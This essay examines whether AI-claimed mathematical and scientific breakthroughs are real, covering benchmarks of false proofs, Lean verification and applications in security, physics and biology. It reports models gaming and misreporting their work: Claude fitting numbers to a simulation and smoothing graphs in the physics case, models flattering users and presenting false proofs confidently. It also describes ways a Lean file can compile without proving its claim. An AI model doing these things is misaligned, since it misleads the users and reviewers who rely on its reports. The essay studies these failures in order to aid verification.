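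Finally, some answers are too vague to be wrong. The writer eggsyntax, who has read many theories that people developed with chatbots, says that some of them add quantities in unrelated units. As a parody, eggsyntax adds the seconds since the Big Bang to the current "level of meaningness". Such a theory predicts nothing in particular, so no experiment could contradict it the way a counterexample could refute a false theorem. Its author can refine it for months without finding evidence against it.

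### How people come to believe in breakthroughs they have not made

eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* because more and more people seemed to be in this position. As a "wild guess", eggsyntax suggested that chatbots had made false beliefs of this kind perhaps ten times as common. The model clearly knows a lot of science, so its praise sounds like an expert's opinion, and the user already hopes that the idea is right.

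Models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This comes partly from training, in which developers adjust models according to which answers people prefer. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier research showing that this process can favour persuasive answers over true ones.

A long conversation makes this worse, because a model bases each reply on everything already in the chat. If it calls an idea promising in its third reply, it may still be building on that idea in its thirtieth, even though nobody has tested it. Asking for a critical review in the same chat may not help much. *QED* found that when a session checked a proof it had written, it tended to accept its own errors. A fresh session with the same model did better but still missed subtle flaws.

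Petrov and colleagues tested a short version of this effect. They asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its reply with a false theorem, and then asked the model to prove it. GPT-5 was largely unaffected. The weaker models accepted the false theorem more often when it appeared to be their own than when it came from the user, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

People can also explain away a warning. One reader found eggsyntax's guide while developing a theory with a chatbot's help, and felt crushed to recognise the project in its description. But the reader half decided that the guide did not apply, because the AI had only helped to organise the ideas, and kept working on the theory. The reader contacted experts, but none replied, probably because they were dealing with many similar messages. The reader therefore had no more evidence than before.

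### How often do models "prove" false statements?

In 2025, AI models often "proved" false statements. Petrov and colleagues took 501 problems from that year's mathematics competitions and changed each one into a plausible but false statement. For example, they asked for a proof that an equation had a solution other than the zero function, which is its only solution. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, "proved" 28.5 per cent of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1 per cent.

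On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 21 per cent of the time if it could solve the original problem and 47 per cent if it could not. This is a bad sign for open problems, which models usually cannot solve. A small model, Qwen3-4B, "proved" more than half of the false statements. But when the researchers asked it to prove the opposite of each one, it nearly always tried to do so, so its answers evidently depended more on what it was asked to prove than on the mathematics.

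BrokenArXiv applied the same idea to research mathematics. In its March 2026 edition, GPT-5.4 scored 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 per cent. A model that always declined to give a proof would have scored 100 per cent. When Dekoninck and colleagues let Gemini criticise and revise its answers, its score rose to 35 per cent. Gemini mostly tried to repair its broken proofs and seldom concluded that the statement was false.

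Then the best models improved quickly. In August, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to a harder edition and did not claim a single false proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and admitted that it could not prove it in the other 91. In September, Dekoninck and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol both the false statements and the corresponding true ones, with 106 attempts at each set:

| GPT-6.1 Sol's response | False statements | True statements |
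|---|---|---|
| Rejected the statement | 55 | 2 |
| Admitted an incomplete proof | 49 | 34 |
| Claimed a full proof | 2 | 70 |

A claim of proof from this model is therefore evidence that the statement is true, since 70 of its 72 claims were about true statements. Some of those 70 proofs may still be invalid, because a true statement can have a bad proof. The two claims about false statements both came from one question, where the model relied on a well-known 1996 theorem that a new paper had just shown to be wrong.

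Other models are far less careful. On the newer editions, a model that always declined would score 67 per cent. In September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 per cent, Grok 4.7 scored 28 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 27 per cent. The last two must usually have claimed to prove the false statement or a slightly altered version of it.

### A model's best performance and its reliability

A model's reputation can also make a wrong answer convincing. People who read that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis may assume that they can trust it with anything easier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they estimated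 how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it tried each question in a group four times.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

All five models were right at least once in 98 per cent or more of the groups, so a demonstration that showed only their best answers would make them look almost perfect. Small differences on one try became large ones across 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29 points behind on all 16. About four points of its shortfall came from refusing harmless questions.

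If Astra's errors were spread evenly, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). Its actual figure is much higher because it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right. On those questions, a user who asked again to check the answer would get the same wrong one and might take the agreement as confirmation.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little for most proofs. In another 8 per cent, which are more relevant, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. A model can easily make the same mistake on an open problem that resembles a solved one.

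The wrong answers seldom came with a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on only 7 per cent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 39 per cent for Anthropic's. In one of Dekoninck and colleagues' tests of research mathematics, however, GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Perhaps models are more cautious when a question looks hard.

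Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their results do not show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They also did not test long proofs, in which errors accumulate as they do over repeated tries. If a proof has 50 steps and each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 36 per cent chance of being right. Models can improve on this by checking their work, if they can detect bad steps.

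### How much of the sceptical view survives?

Confirmed results have refuted the strong sceptical view that models only ever imitate solutions. Nine mathematicians wrote the paper that verified the unit-distance disproof, including Bloom, who had exposed Weil's mistake seven months earlier. Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the disproof did so by applying algebraic number theory to a question about points on a plane. His main complaint still applies here, because Erdős had asked the question and the model only answered it.

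*A Discovery by Accident?* attributes such results to luck. It admits that this is harder to believe because the model wrote the disproof in a single pass, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other passes failed. Later evidence weakens the explanation further. In trials that Bloom ran with Tom Adamczewski, GPT-6 Astra solved the same open problem in all six attempts, which would be very unlikely if it found valid arguments only occasionally, by luck.

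The essay's claim that models cannot tell their good proofs from their bad ones is also too strong. The QED system has one copy of a model write proofs and another check them. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts later agreed with it on all 17. The sample is small, and a checker that is wrong about as many as 16 per cent of the proofs it accepts could still get 17 in a row right. But a model that could not tell valid proofs from invalid ones would be unlikely to get this result.

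The same experiment supports the more modest claim that casual users typically receive wrong or incomplete answers. The checker rejected 197 of the 214 candidates, or 92 per cent. Some of those rejected were drafts that the system later improved, and a few may have been correct, but a user without a checker could have received any of them. The *QED* team also used a plain request to give GPT-5.5 Pro two of the problems their system had solved, five times each. All ten answers left out essential steps.

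A newer model such as GPT-6.1 Sol will probably respond to a hard open problem by saying that it could not find a complete proof. Few people would post that reply online, but a false proof from a weaker model may seem worth sharing, so the wrong answers that circulate will tend to be the convincing ones.

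## How can someone who does not understand an answer tell whether it is right?

A person can often confirm a counterexample with arithmetic, without knowing how it was found. For a long proof, the best substitute for understanding is a computer check in Lean, as long as somebody competent has made sure that Lean checked the right statement. Neither method shows whether the result is new.

### A counterexample anyone can check

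The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It held that if such a rule scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it, so no two lists give the same result.

Claude's counterexample starts with three numbers, x, y and z, and produces three new ones. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the formulas:

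- First number: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second number: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third number: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are both zero, so every term disappears except the z in the first formula. The result is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2. Both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are therefore −1/2, and y² is 9/4. The formulas give:

- First number: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
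- Second number: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third number: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), the signs of x and y are reversed from the previous point, but xy, y² and z are the same, so the first number is again −1/4. Reversing the signs of x and y reverses the sign of every term in the other two formulas, so both still equal 0. All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no rule can undo the map, because it would have to return three different answers for that one point.

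Sending different points to the same place is not enough to disprove the conjecture. Squaring sends both 3 and −3 to 9, but it stretches unevenly, and its slope is zero at 0. The conjecture covers only maps whose Jacobian determinant, which measures the stretching, is the same non-zero constant everywhere. For Claude's map, the determinant is −2, so the map doubles the volume of every tiny region and, because of the minus sign, turns it into its mirror image. Cook explains that a non-zero determinant guarantees that one can undo the map close to any chosen point, but one cannot undo Claude's map as a whole because it sends three points to the same place.

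Free algebra software can confirm the determinant. So can a short program that only does exact arithmetic, by computing the determinant at a point whose coordinates are random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it were not −2 everywhere, it could equal −2 at no more than 14 in a million of these points, and one test would almost certainly expose the error. Asking a chatbot is less reliable, since five of the 14 models that received this formula in July wrongly rejected it.

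*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the map in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean.

### Why a long proof is harder

Few open problems have an answer like this. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority require a proof of a general statement. A thousand successful tests do not prove such a statement, so a reader has to follow every step of the argument and look up every theorem it cites. Careful-looking writing is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct, since AI systems tend to pass quickly over the hardest steps. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports this tendency.

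Even a definite object can be awkward to check. Epoch AI writes a separate checking program for each problem in another of its benchmarks. In July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

### What Lean establishes

Lean checks the steps of a formal proof, so the user doesn't need to understand them. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones and from a few standard axioms.

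A message that a Lean file has compiled is not enough, because a file can compile without proving the intended result. It can contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, include the desired result as an axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all of these with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator checks that the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it exactly match those in a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. After that, a user has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off environment in which Comparator runs.

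But neither program can tell whether the trusted statement means what the user thinks it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For a curve drawn without lifting the pen between two fixed ends, this means that some point is the highest. The paper gives three Lean versions:

- The correct version includes the condition that the set contains at least one point.
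- Another leaves out that condition, which makes it false for the empty set.
- A third says that for every point y there is a point x at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

Lean accepts all three as properly written statements, and a model could prove the trivial one in one line. In the same paper's pilot study, a leading system translated statements from graduate-level analysis and changed the meaning of 19 per cent of them in some way.

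Human review reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match their sources. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 mismatches. Seven of these statements differed slightly from their sources but were no easier to prove, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three made a weaker claim than intended, so the risk of a false success is fairly low for a statement picked at random. The risk is probably higher among statements that an AI has proved, because weaker statements are easier to prove.

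DeepMind's search through 700 Erdős problems in December 2025 had a similar result, although its answers were in ordinary mathematical prose. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts found 63 answers technically correct, but only 13 of them addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. Many of the other 50 were trivial. The model had often misread a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions listed on the Erdős website.

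Sometimes the source is wrong or vague. For problem 75, the model correctly solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the problem. Problem 728 was vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto's initial solution settled one version of it, but no one was sure it was the intended one. He had to go back to the model before the solution was complete.

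A formal proof can also be valid and faithful to the intended problem without being new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's software produced a Lean proof for problem 397. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean cannot detect that a result is old or distinguish an important theorem from an exercise.

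### Can a layperson check a formal statement?

Someone who does not understand an answer can only partly judge it by reading its statement in Lean, because the notation looks familiar enough to mislead. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists some of Lean's conventions. For the counting numbers, which include 0 in Lean, subtraction stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Division rounds down, so 7/2 equals 3, and dividing by 0 gives 0. These conventions are harmless in many statements but change the claim in others, and a reader who doesn't know them will not notice.

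How easily an amateur can check a formal statement also depends on its subject. *OEIS Open* describes conjectures about number sequences as relatively safe to formalise because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. A patient amateur could probably learn to read one. A statement about more complicated objects may depend on a long chain of library definitions, any of which could differ from what the amateur expects.

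It's safer to use a statement that somebody else wrote before the answer existed. The Formal Conjectures library already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Claude's counterexample appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the answer. The library also provided an earlier statement of the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere that Levent Alpöge announced he had solved.

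If no such statement exists, the user can ask for small tests of the definitions. For example, a formal definition of a primitive set should include {6, 10, 15} and exclude {3, 7, 21}. Lean can confirm that the definition does both, and the user can see that both results are correct. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements of this kind.

Another option is to have two people or two models formalise the problem separately, then compare the results. According to *ProofBridge* (2025), nobody has a reliable way to measure directly whether a Lean statement matches ordinary language, but checking in Lean whether two formal statements are equivalent is manageable. The comparison has to be strict because any two true statements are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that Lean can prove "5 is prime" equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational", so it counts two statements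 as matching only if simple rewriting steps turn each into the other.

Comparing two independent translations catches slips such as a forgotten condition or two phrases in the wrong order. It is less useful against a mistake both translators are likely to make, such as taking Erdős's wording literally when he meant something else.

### Getting a proof into Lean

Until recently, a casual user had little hope of formalising a research proof. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, proposed that models write both the proof and the Lean code, while a person checks only that the assumptions and conclusion match the original problem. But they warned readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct yet, because formalising them was taking much longer than expected.

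Agents now do much more of this work. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, gave an AI system an algebra question that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. It found a counterexample in about 45 minutes, but the counterexample was an infinite algebraic structure, which nobody could check by substituting numbers. A second system turned the argument into about 19,000 lines of Lean in 80 hours, using about 70 per cent of one week's allowance on each of three $200-a-month subscriptions. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so writing that much code would take one person roughly 80 to 130 working days. During the run, people supplied only paywalled papers. They also reviewed a simplified version of the theorem, and Comparator confirmed that the proof matched it.

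*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised results on four Erdős problems. One of them was Liam Price's problem, which took 3,988 lines.

A failed attempt at formalisation is only weak evidence against a proof. On 100 statements with known answers from Formal Conjectures, Claude Opus 5 proved 68 when it could use Lean as it worked, and about 39 when it had to write each proof in one go, so some of its failures must have been on true statements. The outcome can also depend on how the statement is written. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time on two difficult theorems when the Lean statement was well formed, and failed when it was written for an incompatible version of Lean.

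The more of the process a user automates, the more important it is to check the formal statement. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), researchers gave the AxiomProver system a description of an open problem and the instruction to "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." It wrote both the formal statement and the proof. The researchers were mathematicians who could read the statement themselves, but a casual user who gave the same instruction would have only the system's account of what it had proved.

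### How reliable are model reviewers?

Asking another model to review a proof is much easier than formalising it. The best evidence for model review is still from *QED*, whose experts accepted all 17 proofs that its verifier had passed. The verifier never sees how the other agent arrived at the proof. Before checking the logic, it compares the proof's claim with the original problem word by word and looks up every citation.

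That small sample is probably less varied than it looks, since the system fully solved only five of 18 projects and several of the proofs must have come from the same few. The result also covers only proofs that passed, so it does not measure how often a wrong proof would pass. If all 197 rejected candidates were wrong and independent of one another, a false-pass rate above 1.5 per cent would have let at least one through 95 per cent of the time. A rate below that would be impressive, but experts do not seem to have read the rejected candidates, and the successive drafts among them were not independent.

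An earlier model reviewer did far worse. In the search that Feng and colleagues describe, the AI agent's own verifier passed 212 of the agent's 700 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of those and found fundamental flaws in 137 (68.5 per cent). The models and problems were different, so QED's stricter procedure may not be the only reason for the gap. A casual user therefore has little reason to trust a model's approval unless someone has measured how often that reviewer is wrong.

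Model reviewers also reject good work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that a Claude model had reported in AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid. Twenty-six were genuine. For the other three, the model had compared the proof with a fuller published one and reported a missing case that the question did not require.

Judgements of formal statements can be even less consistent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) looked at ten pairs of Lean statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. In nine of the pairs, Lean proved the two statements equivalent. In one pair the text was identical, and GPT-5.2 had scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

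### How reliable are experts?

Experts can judge whether a proof answers the intended question and whether it is new, which Lean can't do, but reviewing proofs takes a lot of their time. In the second round of First Proof, two or three referees read each solution, which could run to 12 pages, at a two-day meeting at Harvard. The *QED* team asked most of its experts to read at most one proof per problem to avoid overburdening them.

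Referees don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used First Proof's referee reports to build a test for automatic checkers. It excluded one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained so many errors, which left 29 or 30 solutions. It kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed, 13 of them flawed and three correct. The referees had four grades, so some disagreements may have been over whether a repair was minor or major.

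A favourable opinion may also be provisional. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that three outside experts judged one of its system's proofs new and "likely correct". The experts verified it more fully only later, while helping to prepare a paper. Ju and colleagues note that errors can survive peer review even at top journals, and two eminent mathematicians had already produced false proofs of the Jacobian conjecture.

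Feng and colleagues' experts spent more effort finding out whether somebody had already published a solution, and whether the answer addressed the intended problem, than checking the logic. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched further and consulted outsiders. A 1981 paper had answered one problem, number 1089, in a passing remark, and its authors apparently didn't realise that they had solved it.

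### What is a passed check worth?

Bayes' rule combines the reliability of a check with how likely the answer was to be right beforehand. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, s the share of right ones that pass, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. The chance that a candidate is right, once it has passed, is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of candidate answers are right and that a check passes 90 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are right and 45 of those pass. If the check also passes 10 per cent of the 950 wrong ones, 95 wrong candidates pass. A candidate that passes then has a 45-in-140 chance of being right, or about 32 per cent. If the check passes only 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones, about one gets through, and the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

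It matters more here that a check rejects wrong answers than that it accepts every right one. If a check passed only half of the right answers and 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones, an answer that passed would still have a 96 per cent chance of being right. Lean resembles such a check, because many correct proofs are never successfully formalised but a wrong one almost never passes.

A second opinion helps only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. If a second reviewer with the same 90 and 10 per cent rates erred independently, its approval would raise the chance that the answer is right from 32 to 81 per cent. If it were a copy of the same model and missed exactly the same errors, the chance would stay at 32 per cent.

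These calculations cover only whether the mathematics is correct. In Feng and colleagues' trial, 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the intended problem. Even an answer that passed a perfect check of correctness would therefore have had about a 21 per cent chance of answering Erdős's question, and a smaller chance of being the first to do so.

### What to do with a candidate solution

Someone who can't follow the answer can still do most of the checking before asking an expert. The easiest checks come first because any of them may make the rest unnecessary.

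1. Restate the problem. Copy it from the original source or a maintained list, along with the definitions and any notes on conventions. Then compare it word by word with the claim that the model says it proved. Look for extra assumptions, missing cases and an answer that works only because of a trivial example such as an empty set.

2. Search the literature. Ask a model with web access to look for the result under other names, in competition archives and as a special case of something more general. Read the comments on the problem's web page. Open every source that the proof cites and find the exact theorem. An earlier solution means that the result isn't new, but it may also confirm that the answer is right.

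3. Try to refute it. Have a program test the claim on small cases, and test the intermediate claims too. If the answer is a formula or an object, calculate directly whether it meets every condition. Give the proof to a different model in a new conversation, without mentioning who wrote it or hoping aloud that it is right, and ask for the earliest step that fails. Check the complaint as well, since reviewers raise false alarms.

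4. Formalise it. Use an existing Lean statement if there is one. Otherwise, get two independent versions, compare them and test their definitions on simple examples. Ask an agent to write the proof, then run Comparator with the trusted statement. If the agent can't finish, treat the proof as unconfirmed.

5. Approach an expert. Choose someone who has worked on the problem, or post in its discussion thread if it has one. Send the exact statement, the complete answer, the results of the earlier checks and a plain admission of which parts you don't understand. Include the full transcript and the model's name, since Abouzaid and colleagues ask for complete transcripts in their own public experiment. Ask whether the statement is the intended one and whether the result is known, because those are the questions that the earlier steps are least able to settle.

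## Would a casual prompt work on problems outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, casual prompts work best in software security, where a computer can test many answers by running them. In theoretical physics, an expert may need days to find the mistakes in a plausible calculation, and in biology, a laboratory has to make and test whatever the model designs. AI alignment is the hardest case because there is no agreed test for whether the whole problem has been solved, although models have made progress on the parts that can be scored.

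### Cost and clarity

The answer to a casual prompt still has to be checked. Suppose each attempt costs a dollars, each check costs c dollars, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. The average cost of one confirmed success is (a + c)/p. If an attempt costs $10 and 3 per cent of attempts succeed, each success costs about $330 when checking is automatic and free. If an expert charges $1,000 to read each answer, the cost rises to about $34,000, nearly all of which pays for reading wrong answers.

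The question must also be clear enough that its answer can be checked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from "crisp" to "fuzzy". Experts can verify and agree on the result of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. The dangerous ones are those that people reliably misjudge. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

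Some clearly defined questions still take a lot of work to answer. For example, finding out whether a protein binds to its target requires making the protein. The times below are rough estimates.

| Problem | Is the question clear? | How people check an answer | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical counterexample | Yes | Arithmetic or algebra software | Minutes |
| Flaw in a computer program | Mostly | Run the program and see whether it fails | Minutes |
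| Training method with a set score | Yes, once somebody has chosen the score | Train a model and test it | An hour or two |
| Long mathematical proof | Yes | Lean, or expert referees | Hours to months |
| Calculation in theoretical physics | Usually, to a specialist | An expert repeats the steps and compares known cases | Days or weeks |
| New protein | Yes | A laboratory makes it and tests it | Weeks, or years for a medicine |
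| Alignment of a very capable AI | No | No agreed test | Unknown |

If checking matters most, casual prompts should do well near the top of this table and badly near the bottom. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this prediction.

### Software security

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious weaknesses in software overnight and had a complete, working result in the morning. In the company's more systematic tests, the prompt was a paragraph that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability in the program, and the model made almost all its findings without further human help. That prompt is about as casual as Jarred Sumner's request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis.

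The model could test each suspected flaw by running the program. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on a kind of flaw that standard tools detect automatically, and they say they chose it partly because it is easy to verify. False reports therefore rarely survived. All 112 reports of such flaws that an earlier model sent about the Firefox browser were genuine. The same prompt would probably produce more false alarms when looking for flaws that make a program quietly do something its owner never wanted, because standard tools may not detect them.

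As with the amateurs in mathematics, a few successes don't establish a success rate. In one search, a thousand runs on a single operating system cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Someone who entered the prompt once would probably have missed it.

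The ability also appeared suddenly. A model that Anthropic had described a month earlier almost never managed the harder part of this work unaided. Anthropic had not trained the new model specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A casual prompt that fails with one model may therefore succeed with the next, as happened with the First Proof problems.

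Human judgement is needed again once the flaw is confirmed, because somebody has to decide how serious it is, tell the software's maintainers, and wait for them to fix it. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but Anthropic still had them check every report before sending it. At the time, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

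A casual prompt is also more likely to work on familiar software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on widely used programs like those in their training data, and are probably weakest on unusual ones such as the software inside medical devices. An expert in such software could partly make up for that weakness, but a casual user could not.

### Theoretical physics

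Physics shares much of its mathematics with the problems that AI has solved, but its answers are harder to check. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, tried to get a complete research paper from a single request. He describes the attempt in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), an article for Anthropic. His prompt was short but expert, naming the calculation, the level of accuracy, the simulation to compare with and the final graph. He gave it to all the leading models, and they "failed pitifully".

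Schwartz had deliberately picked a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself. Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to describe the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons collide with their antiparticles. At one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximations give nonsense, and the task was to correct the prediction there.

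He then tried again, supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through text prompts alone. He had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and after three days Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft. When he read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting numbers to make its graphs agree with the simulation. In a later graph, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and smoothed the curve to make it look better.

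Claude could change the calculation until it matched the simulation meant to check it, so their agreement proved very little. A model can't make Lean accept a false step in this way.

A worse mistake was in the formula at the start of the paper, on which everything else depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first too. Once he found the problem, Claude fixed it after a two-sentence prompt, but he had needed hours to be sure of what to write. Those two sentences would look like a casual prompt to anyone who saw only the transcript.

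Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, which helped, but he found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. The finished paper took 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his time over two weeks. He estimates that the same work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Someone without his training would probably have stopped at the polished-looking draft on day three.

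These models are now a year old, so the failure of the one-shot prompt is weak evidence of what would happen today. The physics blog 4gravitons has since discussed a case in which Claude Science took "a significant next step" in an existing research programme for about $1,000, without much guidance. The blogger was not surprised, because the work followed a difficult but known recipe, and good scientific AI systems can now carry out such recipes consistently. In physics, a fairly casual request may therefore already be enough when a recipe exists. We can infer much less from this case about problems for which physicists would first have to invent the recipe.

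Physicists disagree about whether models can also choose the questions. Schwartz thinks models are very creative but lack "taste", the sense of which directions are worth following. At a meeting reported by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, went further and said asking good questions is "100% our domain", at least so far. He also argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, whereas a good physicist gives a different one. The mathematical results are evidence against his claim about consensus answers, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved Liam Price's problem by avoiding the first step that every expert had taken. But Erdős and his colleagues had supplied the question, so the solution doesn't show that models can ask good ones. A casual user can copy an open mathematics question from a website, while in physics the user may need an expert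 to say which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer.

### Why biology still needs a laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so a common first goal is to design a protein that binds to a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets the company tried.

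GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structure of each target. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow that fit. A user can describe the desired position and shape in ordinary language, so the request could be fairly casual, but somebody has to know which target matters and provide its structure.

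A company called Onava made 322 of the small proteins and found that 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. oaoage's Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) attributes 18 of these successes to IL-17A and only one to TrkA, the hardest target. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the overall rate with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built specifically for protein design. The comparison is loose because the two tests may have used different targets and methods.

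GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised biology models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and selected which candidates to test. All 322 designs had already passed a selection by computer, but only 35 of them (10.9 per cent) showed binding when Onava made them, so the laboratory was necessary to identify the ones that worked.

The models did better when they started from proteins that people already knew how to use. In a second experiment, they redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that touch the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound to it. Changing a working design is probably easier than inventing one, just as varying a known proof is easier than finding a new method.

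A molecule that binds to its target must still pass other tests before it can be a useful medicine. It must not interfere with other proteins, and it must remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe. Each of these requires further experiments, and testing safety eventually requires human volunteers. A better prompt or a longer run can improve the candidates, but it can't provide measurements that nobody has made. Schwartz similarly advises students to consider experimental science because no amount of computing can reveal what is inside a human cell.

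The formula for the cost of a success gives a different result here because checking a design requires laboratory work. The laboratory tested about nine designs for each one that bound. That rate is good for a company with the right equipment, but a casual user at home can't test even one design.

### Could a model solve alignment if somebody asked?

In 2023, AgentGPT ran for 30 seconds and output a claim that it had solved AI alignment, which people could dismiss without an expert's help. A current model's answer would be much harder to dismiss, and some of it might be useful.

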